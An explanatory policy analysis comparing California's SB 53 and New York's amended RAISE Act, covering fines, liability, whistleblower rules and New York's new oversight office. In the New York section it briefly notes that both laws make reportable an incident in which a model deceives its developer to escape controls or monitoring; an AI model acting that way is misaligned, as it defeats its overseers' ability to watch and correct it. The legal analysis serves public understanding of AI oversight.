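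Wiener's allies wanted a transparency law. The bill's three sponsors, the advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, all still backed it after the cuts. In a joint letter in July, Secure AI Project and other groups had presented the bill as a way to enact four of the expert report's recommendations, and argued that it required little of large companies beyond what they already did voluntarily.

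Anthropic was the only major developer to support the bill publicly. In its letter to legislators, it welcomed "disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It argued that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety programs to keep up with competitors. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law, but did not want to wait for one. It had mentioned a revenue threshold of $100 million in its transparency proposal that July, so the final threshold of $500 million exempted more companies than Anthropic had suggested.

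In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks in place of compliance with state rules, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The final law includes a much narrower version. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are about as strict as California's, or stricter. A developer can then satisfy the state's reporting rules by following that document or law. International frameworks don't qualify, and the developer must still publish its safety framework. Google took no public position, and Meta launched a political fund to resist regulation.

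Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association, opposed the bill outright. In a July letter, it called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and warned that planning for speculative misuse would take resources away from actual harms, especially at start-ups. Part of the letter was out of date, because the association criticized a threshold based on $100 million of computing costs, which Wiener had already replaced with one of 10^26 operations. The concern for start-ups was also overstated, because few could afford to train a model that large.

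The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies, including TechNet, said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. They set out their objections in detail in July, in a letter that the privacy committee reproduced, and many of the September changes match what they asked for:

- They objected to describing safety measures "in specific detail", which they compared to a bank posting a map of its security cameras online. Under the final text, a developer describes how it "approaches" each topic.
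- They objected to letting the Attorney General redefine which companies the law covers, and legislators removed that power.
- They complained about the words "scheme, or course of conduct" and "assist in a cyberattack", and both phrases disappeared.
- They wanted to exclude publicly available information, federal operations and harms to which a model had not materially contributed. The final definition has an exclusion for each.

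This doesn't prove that the coalition wrote the amendments, since other participants may have wanted the same changes. Legislators went further on contractors than the coalition had asked. The coalition had objected to calling contractors "employees", but suggested a broader term that would cover both groups.

The coalition also failed to get several things it wanted. It argued that the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. It also wanted a clear statement that developers are not responsible for models that other companies have substantially modified, and more time to investigate incidents before reporting them. In September it asked that developers get at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The July text had given developers 30 days to correct minor first violations, but the final text dropped that period.

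### What the fine punishes

Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The $10 million maximum applied only to a developer that knowingly committed a dangerous violation and had done so before. The July text set lower limits for all other violations. In the table below, "serious danger" means a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe.

| Violation | Maximum in July | Maximum in the final law |
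|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, without serious danger | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing without serious danger, or unknowing with it | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with serious danger, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with serious danger, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The maximum penalty therefore fell for repeat offenders and rose for less serious violations. The amount must depend on the severity of the violation, so a court would be unlikely to impose a penalty near $1 million for a report filed a week late. But a company that repeatedly and knowingly endangered people would face the same limit each time, and a law on catastrophic risk should focus most on such companies.

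The final law lets the state fine a large frontier developer for four things:

- failing to publish or submit a required document that meets the law's requirements;
- making a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

Causing a disaster is not on the list. If a model helped someone kill 60 people, its developer would owe nothing under this section as long as it had followed its framework, reported the incident on time and told the truth throughout. But a developer that skipped a test it had promised in its framework could owe up to $1 million, even if nobody was hurt. Destroying the unredacted text of a report after one year, instead of keeping it for five, would also not clearly fall under any of the four items.

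SB 53 sets a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, not a penalty for a mass-casualty event, so the best-known criticism of the fine is misleading. The San Francisco Public Press divided $1 million by the 50 people in the definition of catastrophic risk and concluded that the penalty for such an event came to $20,000 per life. The same method would give $200 per life for an attack that killed 5,000 people, although the developer's violation might be identical. A developer could also commit several violations in connection with one disaster. If it skipped a promised test, claimed to have run it and then failed to report the resulting deaths, the Attorney General could seek a separate penalty for each violation, up to $3 million in total.

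The $20,000 figure reflects a reasonable concern that the fine is too small to influence the companies that face it. The smallest developers that can be fined have just over $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is about 0.2% of that. For Google or Meta it is a far smaller share. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the newspaper that even a low fine sends a message, because without any financial penalty companies would have no reason to comply. A company might also comply to avoid the publicity of a lawsuit. But if following the framework would delay a valuable product by several months, a $1 million fine alone is unlikely to make the company comply.

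Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, not an injured person, a city or a competitor. Wiener's draft of 8 July already contained this restriction, so it was not a late concession. Enforcement therefore depends on the priorities and budget of one office. The Senate floor analysis reported that the state Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year. The department said it could not carry out the bill without additional money, and the bill provided none. Part of the estimate was for handling incident reports, which legislators later assigned to the Office of Emergency Services, so the final cost may be lower.

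### Whether legislators traded liability away

SB 53 never contained liability provisions, though critics often include liability in what California gave up to pass the bill. The San Francisco Public Press wrote that late amendments in California and New York had removed some of the "powerful liability, transparency and financial remedies" in the original proposals. For SB 53, this is right about transparency and the largest fine but wrong about liability.

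The liability rules were in SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. No version of SB 53 made developers pay damages for a disaster or set a standard of care for their models. The spring versions covered whistleblowers and CalCompute, and the July text added fines for breaking the transparency rules. Wiener had left the liability rules out of SB 53 months before the talks of August and September.

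The word "liability" may cause some of the confusion. The privacy committee wrote that liability under SB 53 "is capped to a maximum of one million dollars". It was describing the civil penalty, but a reader could easily think a developer can never owe more than $1 million, whatever its model does.

Under a clause near the end of the bill, the duties in SB 53 add to those in other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". If a model contributes to someone's death, the family can still sue the developer for negligence, and the $1 million limit does not apply to the damages a jury might award. Obeying SB 53 doesn't give a developer immunity either. The clause was already in the July text, and the September amendments did not change it.

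Such a case would still be hard to win. The family would generally have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and that its failure to meet that duty caused the death. The developer could answer that a criminal who misused the model was the real cause. SB 53 doesn't ease these legal requirements, but it may help with evidence. A published framework shows which dangers the company had foreseen and which precautions it thought appropriate. If the company didn't take those precautions, a lawyer could ask why.

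California's 2025 law left out the liability provision in the 2024 bill, which would have given the state a new power to sue over unsafe conduct. People who are harmed kept the rights they already had.

### The case for the cuts and the complaint that they were too small

Supporters of the final bill defended it as a first step. Woodside of the Secure AI Project called its transparency rules "evidence-generating policy" that could guide later laws. He told the San Francisco Public Press that with AI "we don't really know what the harms are going to be". On 11 September, Diane Dixon, a Republican on the privacy committee who voted for the bill, asked Wiener how he knew it would not stifle innovation. He replied that if the state did nothing and something went badly wrong, the reaction could damage innovation far more.

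Woodside's argument is a good reason to prefer a transparency law to a liability law while the risks are uncertain, but it does little to justify many of the late amendments, which reduced the evidence the law would produce. Legislators would have learned something useful from audits, public assessments of internal use, reports of stolen model weights and notice that a model had crossed a danger threshold. Some of these cuts can be justified, but only by arguments for secrecy, such as the danger of helping attackers, and those arguments are no reason to give the state itself less information.

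The better defense of the cuts is that Newsom might not have signed a stronger bill. He had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, his office took part in the talks, and a second veto would have left California with no frontier AI law. But nobody has shown that Newsom insisted on any particular cut. His own experts had recommended third-party assessment, and the audits would not have begun until 2030, so he could probably have accepted them without contradicting what he said in 2024. He seems more likely to have rejected SB 1047's liability rules a second time.

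Trade groups complained that even the final bill went too far. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association told the privacy committee that a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" was excessive. They called quarterly summaries of internal risk unnecessary and warned that hackers could steal them from the state. They said 15 days might be too short to establish the facts of an incident.

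The objection to the paperwork was reasonable, because legislators had removed the $10,000 limit for harmless mistakes and the chance to correct a first one. A short correction period for late documents would have done the public little harm. The other burdens look manageable for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer can choose a different reasonable schedule for the summaries, and it can amend an incident report when it learns more. Anthropic also told legislators that it and many other frontier companies already followed the practices in the bill. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since the law would cost it less than competitors that did not follow them, but its statement also suggests that the work is affordable.

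The same trade groups argued that the bill wrongly ignored small developers whose models might be dangerous. They wrote that it applied only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, but the 5 September amendments had just added lighter duties for smaller frontier developers. If small developers are as risky as the groups suggested, the remedy would be to give them more duties, which the letter did not propose.

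## Whistleblower protection in the final law

Since the final law requires no audits, California depends heavily on employees to report a developer that breaks its own safety framework. SB 53 added a chapter to the state's Labor Code that forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report dangers or violations. An older statute, section 1102.5 of the same code, protects employees in every industry who report legal violations. Critics and defenders of SB 53 disagree about how well the two statutes work together.

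### Who can report what

The new chapter protects a "covered employee", which it defines as an employee responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition lists no job titles. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a court could limit it to staff who work on catastrophic risk, or extend it to everyone who helps keep the company's data secure.

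The broader reading is plausible because the chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident. That definition includes a theft of model weights that causes only property damage, whereas the incident-reporting rules count a theft only if someone is hurt. It also covers foundation models in general, not just those above the compute threshold. Wiener told legislators that the whistleblower protections "do apply to smaller models as well", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The employer must still be a frontier developer, so the chapter does not cover a company that has built only small models.

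This definition determines which employees are covered, but not what they can report. The chapter protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information shows either of two things:

- the company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that stems from a catastrophic risk;
- the developer has violated SB 53's rules on transparency and incident reporting.

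Suppose thieves steal a frontier model's weights and use the model to take $5 million from a bank. An employee responsible for preventing such thefts could be a covered employee, but the chapter might not protect her for reporting this one. The loss is far below $1 billion, and the company has no duty to tell the state about a theft that injured nobody. She would need other grounds, such as evidence that the company had ignored the security measures in its framework.

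California's general whistleblower law covers only reports of violations. The chapter's main addition was to protect reports of a danger, even if the danger breaks no law and hasn't yet hurt anyone. But the danger must meet the Act's threshold for a catastrophic risk, so a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough, as the Institute for Law & AI points out.

A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Luskin (2025) notes in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The chapter doesn't mention journalists, the public, or the Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must send their incident reports to that office.

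It is also unclear what would happen after someone reports a danger when the company has broken no law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Attorney General can pass the report on to other officials but has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases.

### The anonymous channel and the right to sue

Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused of wrongdoing. All frontier developers must inform covered employees of their rights.

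An employee can use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but she needs reasonable cause for her belief to sue over retaliation under the new chapter. An employee who sends an anonymous report based on an honest hunch might therefore have no claim if the company works out who she is and fires her. The Act doesn't forbid the company from trying to identify her, which might be easy if only a small safety team has access to the channel.

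She could instead call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. State officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, as the Senate Judiciary Committee explained in its April 2025 analysis of the bill.

The rules for a retaliation lawsuit favor the employee. She first has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even if she had not made the report. A company that fired her a week after her report, for example, would want earlier records of poor performance. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her reasonable attorney's fees.

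She can also ask for an injunction, such as a court order that stops the company from punishing her while the case continues. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether refusing the order would deter other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force if the company appeals.

It is less certain whether an employee who wins a case can recover damages. Luskin criticizes the chapter for not specifying back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and expects the omission to cause further litigation. The Institute for Law & AI expects a successful employee to receive damages. The Act preserves remedies under other state laws, which supports the Institute's view.

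The Attorney General cannot seek SB 53's $1 million penalty for retaliation. The state's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 under the older law, but that would hardly deter one with more than $500 million in revenue. The threat of a lawsuit and the publicity it would bring is a more serious deterrent.

### The removal of contractors

The rules on lawsuits had been in the bill since the spring and survived the amendments of September 2025, but legislators narrowed the group of people who could use them. The April version protected employees generally, and by July Wiener had extended the protection to contractors. The July text also barred developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that assess catastrophic risk, or those firms' employees.

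The final text removed whistleblower protection for both contractors and outside firms. Before the vote, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned legislators that this left auditors and red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, unprotected. Auditors and red-teamers are often the outsiders best placed to see a model's dangers.

The amendments also limited the chapter to employees with safety duties, although the July draft may already have had a similar limit for some workers. In a July letter reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted a phrase about people "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing critical risk". They complained that even this phrase could cover anyone who tested a model, and warned that employees might abuse the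 protection and harm a company's trade secrets and reputation.

### An evaluator, an engineer and a contractor

Suppose Birch, the invented company with $800 million in revenue, has promised in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it.

A safety evaluator on Birch's staff runs the test and finds that a model can guide a novice through making a deadly virus. Her managers decide to release the model with weak filters, which the framework allows. She is a covered employee, so SB 53 protects her if she tells the Attorney General, provided she has reasonable cause to believe the release creates a danger on the required scale. She doesn't have to wait for an attack. Section 1102.5 would not protect her report, because Birch has broken no law. If Birch had skipped the test, both statutes would protect her.

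An engineer who works on Birch's billing software learns that the company released the model without the promised test. He is probably not a covered employee under SB 53. But section 1102.5 covers any employee who reports a violation of a state statute, and Birch violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. In the text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code* (2026), the section covers reports to any "government or law enforcement agency", so he could go to the Office of Emergency Services as well as the Attorney General. He could also tell a manager. The Institute for Law & AI says that he would benefit from a similar shift in the burden of proof and could seek an injunction.

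If Birch had never promised the test, the engineer would have no violation to report, even if he were right that the model was dangerous. A vague framework therefore limits what most of a company's employees can safely report, as well as what the Attorney General can enforce. Luskin suggests that an employee in the engineer's position could instead bring an ordinary lawsuit for wrongful discharge, which California courts allow when a firing violates public policy.

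The third person is a self-employed tester whom Birch hires for three weeks to look for ways around the model's filters. She discovers the danger and the skipped test. If she tells the Attorney General and Birch ends her contract, neither statute protects her, because both cover only employees. A contractor who had worked full-time for Birch for years might persuade a court that she was really an employee, but that would be hard to argue after three weeks. If a testing firm employed her, section 1102.5 might stop the firm from firing her, but it would not stop Birch from taking its business elsewhere. A firm that depended on Birch would therefore have good reason to discourage her from reporting.

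### The claim that the protection is an illusion

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized how few workers the law protects and which dangers they can report. His investigation, published by the San Francisco Public Press on 29 December, quoted two groups that had supported an early draft. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, said that protecting fewer workers threatened transparency in an industry with little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which campaigns for transparency and oversight, said legislators had "winnowed down" protections that she had wanted to be broad and standard.

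The newspaper also compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for the aviation, car and railroad industries. Those laws protect employees and contractors who report safety hazards, even if no one has broken the law. California's health care law extends protection to patients too. These examples show that SB 53 was not the first law to protect reports about lawful but unsafe practices, although Wiener had called it the first he knew of.

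A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53, such as a false statement about a model's safety, before anyone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press wrongly said that the law protects employees only after someone has been hurt, unless they predict a catastrophe. It treated the four kinds of critical safety incident as a list of what employees can report, but the chapter uses them to define who is covered. The text supports the answer Wiener gave when the newspaper asked whether the law protected reports made before harm occurs: "I think it would be before or after."

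The comparison also left out section 1102.5. It listed violations of the law as reportable only by "an employee in a narrow safety role", but SB 53 expressly preserves other employees' right to report violations under that older statute. The newspaper's criticism is much stronger for contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and for ordinary employees who see a danger but no violation.

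Rosenberg exaggerated in saying that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove in advance how much damage a risk would cause, because the statute requires only reasonable cause. But the numerical threshold is still a problem. An evaluator may have good evidence that a model could help with a chemical attack without knowing whether the attack would injure 30 people or 300, and she risks her career if a judge later finds her estimate unreasonable. Luskin calls such a threshold unprecedented in whistleblower law.

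The newspaper also described how AI companies had used contracts to keep people quiet. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told the US Senate in 2024 that departing employees stood to lose all their equity in the company if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. The newspaper noted that SB 53 doesn't mention such clawbacks. The law does ban contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, and that ban would probably cover a contract that took away their shares for going to the Attorney General. But a company could still use clawbacks to discourage public criticism.

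### The defense of a narrow rule

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the limits as a balance between protecting the public and protecting trade secrets. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protection unfairly, and that companies did not want whistleblowers to drag them "in public or in private".

SB 53 weakens this argument by protecting only reports to public authorities or people inside the company, not to the press. Covered employees' reports are also exempt from the state's public records law. Letting contractors tell the Attorney General about a danger would not entitle them to publish a company's secrets. More reports would take up more of the state's time, but legislators could have limited that burden by covering only contractors who test models or assess their risks.

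Trade groups made a different argument in September, telling the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that existing law already protected AI whistleblowers and that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion. They cited a state law on unsafe working conditions and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a corporate fraud law that they said also protects reports of dangers to public health or safety. They were right that ordinary employees have more protection than SB 53's definition of "covered employee" suggests, since section 1102.5 covers reports of illegal conduct. But none of these laws clearly protects an evaluator who reports that a lawful product could help someone kill people far from her workplace, a gap Newsom's experts had identified.

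### What the public will learn about reports

No official figures exist yet on how often employees used the new protections in 2026. The Attorney General's annual summaries don't begin until 2027, and companies don't have to publish reports from their internal channels. The summaries will include reports that covered employees make under the new chapter. If the billing engineer at Birch reported a violation under section 1102.5, the summaries would not have to include his report.

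## New York's RAISE Act compared with California's law

When Newsom signed SB 53, the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed in June 2025 looked like the stricter of the two. The San Francisco Public Press suggested that the bill "may have better withstood" lobbying by the big AI companies, and its comparison rested on four differences:

- New York could fine a developer up to $30 million for a repeat violation, while California's limit was $1 million.
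- Developers in New York would have to report incidents that showed an increased risk of serious harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt.
- New York officials could read most of what a company had redacted from its published safety plan.
- New York's bill also covered some smaller models derived from frontier models.

The comparison was fair at the time, but Governor Kathy Hochul then agreed to sign the bill only if legislators rewrote it. New York does this through chapter amendments, in which the governor signs the bill as it stands and the legislature later passes the agreed changes. Hochul and the legislature reached a deal in December 2025. The amendments became law in March 2026 and altered or removed all four differences.

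### The bill of June 2025

The June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered companies based on their spending. A large developer had to have trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A frontier model had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, as in California, and its final training run had to cost more than $100 million at market prices. The text set no revenue threshold, so a well-funded start-up with no revenue could have had the same duties as Google.

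The bill also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A distilled version of a frontier model counted if the computing cost more than $5 million, but this rule applied only to companies that were already large developers. A small firm that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have had no duties because its spending was far below the $100 million total.

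Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to New York's Attorney General's office and its Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Officials could then ask for a fuller version, with redactions only where federal law justified them. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

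The June bill set a safety standard, which SB 53 never did. It would have required large developers to take appropriate precautions against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and prohibited them from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk. The bill defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation, so the ban would also have applied to much internal use.

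Developers had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Safety incidents included theft of model weights, a critical failure of safety controls, unauthorized use and a model acting without a user's request, provided the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm.

In other respects the June bill was weaker than California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) noted that California's law defined catastrophic risk more broadly, required transparency reports and protected whistleblowers. In New York's bill, "critical harm" required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. If a terrorist used a model to kill people, the deaths counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing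 them, the attack was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

The June bill, as passed, did not require independent audits either, although the California Assembly's privacy committee had told its members that New York's legislature had voted for them.

### Hochul's rewrite

Hochul sent a marked-up bill back to the legislature on 9 December 2025, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Her proposal replaced almost all of its text with SB 53's, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Talks seemed to stall at first because Hochul treated the proposal as her best offer and legislators thought it too weak.

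The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, then won back part of what they had lost. Hochul had proposed giving companies 15 days to report an incident, and requiring reports only of incidents that had definitely happened. The agreement restored the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened. It also required companies to describe their safety measures in detail and created a new state office to oversee the law. The sponsors did not recover the spending test or the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December.

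Gounardes introduced the amendments on 8 January 2026, and they became law on 27 March, according to LegiPlex (2026), a legislative tracking service. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the June version, replaced it with a new article, and moved the starting date to 1 January 2027. The June version was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law, so on a literal reading it was in force for eight days before the amendments replaced it.

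### What survived

| Provision | June 2025 bill | Text after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| Officials' access to redacted text | On request, unless federal law required the redaction | No specific right |
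| Distilled models | Covered if computing cost more than $5 million | No special rule |
| Companies with the full duties | More than $100 million spent on training compute | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Unreasonably risky models | Developer could not deploy them | No ban |
| Court orders against a developer | Attorney General could seek them | Not mentioned |

New York cut its fines to a tenth of their original level, as California had done with its own maximum. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the June maximum of $30 million would have been about 6% of that revenue, and the final maximum of $3 million is about 0.6%.

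The change to incident reports may matter more. Suppose hackers copy the model weights of Birch, the invented company with $800 million in revenue, but nobody has yet used them to hurt anyone. Under the June bill, Birch would have had 72 hours to report the theft if there was clear evidence that it had raised the risk of critical harm. Under the final law, Birch has no duty to report it. The final law keeps the deadline and the "reasonable belief" rule but applies them to a much shorter list of events. The list still includes one kind of incident that doesn't require any harm, in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. California's law has the same provision.

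Officials lost their right to see redacted text, but they may regain some access through regulation, because the new office can consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The law doesn't say whether the office could demand unredacted copies, and a developer would probably argue that the office could not override the right to redact.

The special rule for distilled models is gone, so a distilled model is now covered only if it meets the ordinary threshold of 10^26 operations. A small, cheap version of a frontier model may fall far below that.

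The rewrite also improved the bill in several places. The definition of catastrophic risk now starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the final text drops the demanding test for attacks by other people. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must publish short transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, whereas the June bill placed duties only on large developers. The rule on false statements is also broader. The June bill prohibited only knowing falsehoods in or about the documents it required, while the final text covers any materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith.

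### The two laws side by side

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | The same thresholds, but only for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; exempts academic research at New York universities |
| Framework | Publish and follow a plan describing how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Publish and follow a plan describing "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten topics |
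| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred; the same 24-hour rule |
| Reportable incidents | Theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; dangerous deception of the developer by a model | The same four kinds |
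| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Responsible office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | Required of large frontier developers, who also pay fees |
| Changes to the rules | Department of Technology makes recommendations to the Legislature | The office can issue regulations and add reporting requirements |
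| Whistleblower protection | Covers certain employees | None in the Act |
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, doubted that the change from "approaches" to "handles" would matter in practice. The words "in detail" are more useful. New York's Attorney General can seek a fine if a large developer fails to publish a compliant framework, so she could argue that a company with a vague framework has broken the law, even if it has followed that framework. California legislators removed a similar phrase from their bill after the Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to it.

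Three violations could cost a developer up to $3 million in California. New York sets a higher fine for later violations, so the limit there would be $7 million if a court treated the second and third as "subsequent". As in California, frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue don't face these fines.

Gluck's chart also lists court orders among the Attorney General's remedies in New York. The amended section on violations mentions only civil penalties, so any power to stop a developer's conduct would have to come from another law.

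New York's office has more control than California's over the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. A developer needs the New York office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule, while in California written notice is enough. New York's office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies, which SB 53 doesn't expressly allow, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General.

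California's clearest advantage is its whistleblower chapter. In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James publicized a portal for tech workers who have information about dangerous AI development, but the RAISE Act itself does not protect those workers from retaliation, so they have to rely on other laws.

### Why New York moved toward California's text

Hochul gave two main reasons. In her approval message, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). She also wanted the states to agree, and said in a statement that building on California's law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). She signed the bill about a week after President Trump issued an executive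 order against state AI laws.

The sponsors described the same negotiations as a fight with the industry. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from Gounardes and Bores, said that lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. Gounardes told reporters that New York had "fought back" and passed the strongest law in the country. Bores said the deal showed that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety" that some in the industry had claimed it was. Neither explained publicly why they accepted so much of Hochul's text, but she could have vetoed the bill if they had refused.

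Industry representatives emphasized consistency. In *Tech:NYC Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*, Samuels thanked Hochul on behalf of New York City's technology industry and wrote that "coordination matters". The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the closer match with California's law could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states.

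Hochul's objection about specificity has some merit. The June bill required "appropriate" safeguards and banned "unreasonable" risks without specifying how a developer should measure either, while the final law lists ten topics that a framework must cover. But the objection can't explain the lower fines, since the original $30 million limit was as specific as the final $3 million limit. The right to inspect redacted text was also fairly specific.

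Consistency is a good reason to use the same definitions and ask for the same documents, because a company can then write one framework for both states. It is a weaker reason for the other cuts. A higher fine creates no extra work for a company that obeys the law, and letting officials read an existing document creates very little. Having to report thefts of model weights to New York alone would have been an additional duty, but the requirement to report within 72 hours is also an additional duty, and Hochul accepted it.

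### Whether New York withstood the lobbying

The San Francisco Public Press was right about the bill that New York's legislature passed, but its suggestion did not hold for the final law. That law dropped the ban on unreasonably risky models, along with most or all of each of the four advantages in the newspaper's comparison. The newspaper had hedged its suggestion with "may have" and noted that Hochul still had to decide.

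It is harder to show that lobbying caused the losses. The sponsors said that opponents had spent millions, but they did not identify who had asked Hochul for which change, and she may have wanted to match California for her own reasons. Even so, the industry benefited from its earlier success in California, where legislators had amended SB 53 in ways that matched many of the trade groups' objections. Hochul started from that amended text, so New York adopted several of those concessions, including the narrow rule on stolen model weights, whether or not anyone lobbied for them again.

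Gounardes's claim to have passed the strongest law in the country was defensible in December 2025 for the reporting deadline, the fines and the powers of the new office, but it was not true for whistleblower protections. The final RAISE Act is somewhat stricter than SB 53 overall, but it is much closer to SB 53 than to the bill the New York legislature first passed.

### The new office and its register

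In January 2026, Hochul proposed calling the office the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) and placing it in the Department of Financial Services (Bloomberg Government, *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount*, 2026). DIGIT is now part of that department, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. It did not hire its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, until September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company, became deputy director, responsible for overseeing the law's introduction.

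DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. Each has to file a disclosure statement that gives:

- its identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York;
- its major owners;
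- three people whom officials can contact about the law.

A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, and many will have no such owner. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners.

From 1 January, a large developer also needs a published framework that it follows and a way to recognize incidents quickly enough to report them within 72 hours. It must send summaries of its internal-use risk assessments to DIGIT and publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A company that already complies with SB 53 can reuse much of this work, but it should check that its framework is detailed enough for New York.

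Registration resembles a license in that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. But the law sets no safety test for registering, and it does not authorize DIGIT to reject a developer because its model is dangerous. After a hearing, DIGIT can fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. The Attorney General might also be able to seek up to $1 million, on the ground that the developer failed to transmit a required document. When the portal opened, a state spokesperson declined to give details of how the state would act against unregistered companies, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

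The register should still show which companies are large frontier developers, a question California's law leaves open. DIGIT must publish a list of registered developers, without their contact details. Smaller frontier developers don't have to register, so a firm like Alder, the invented company with $120 million in revenue, would remain hard to identify.

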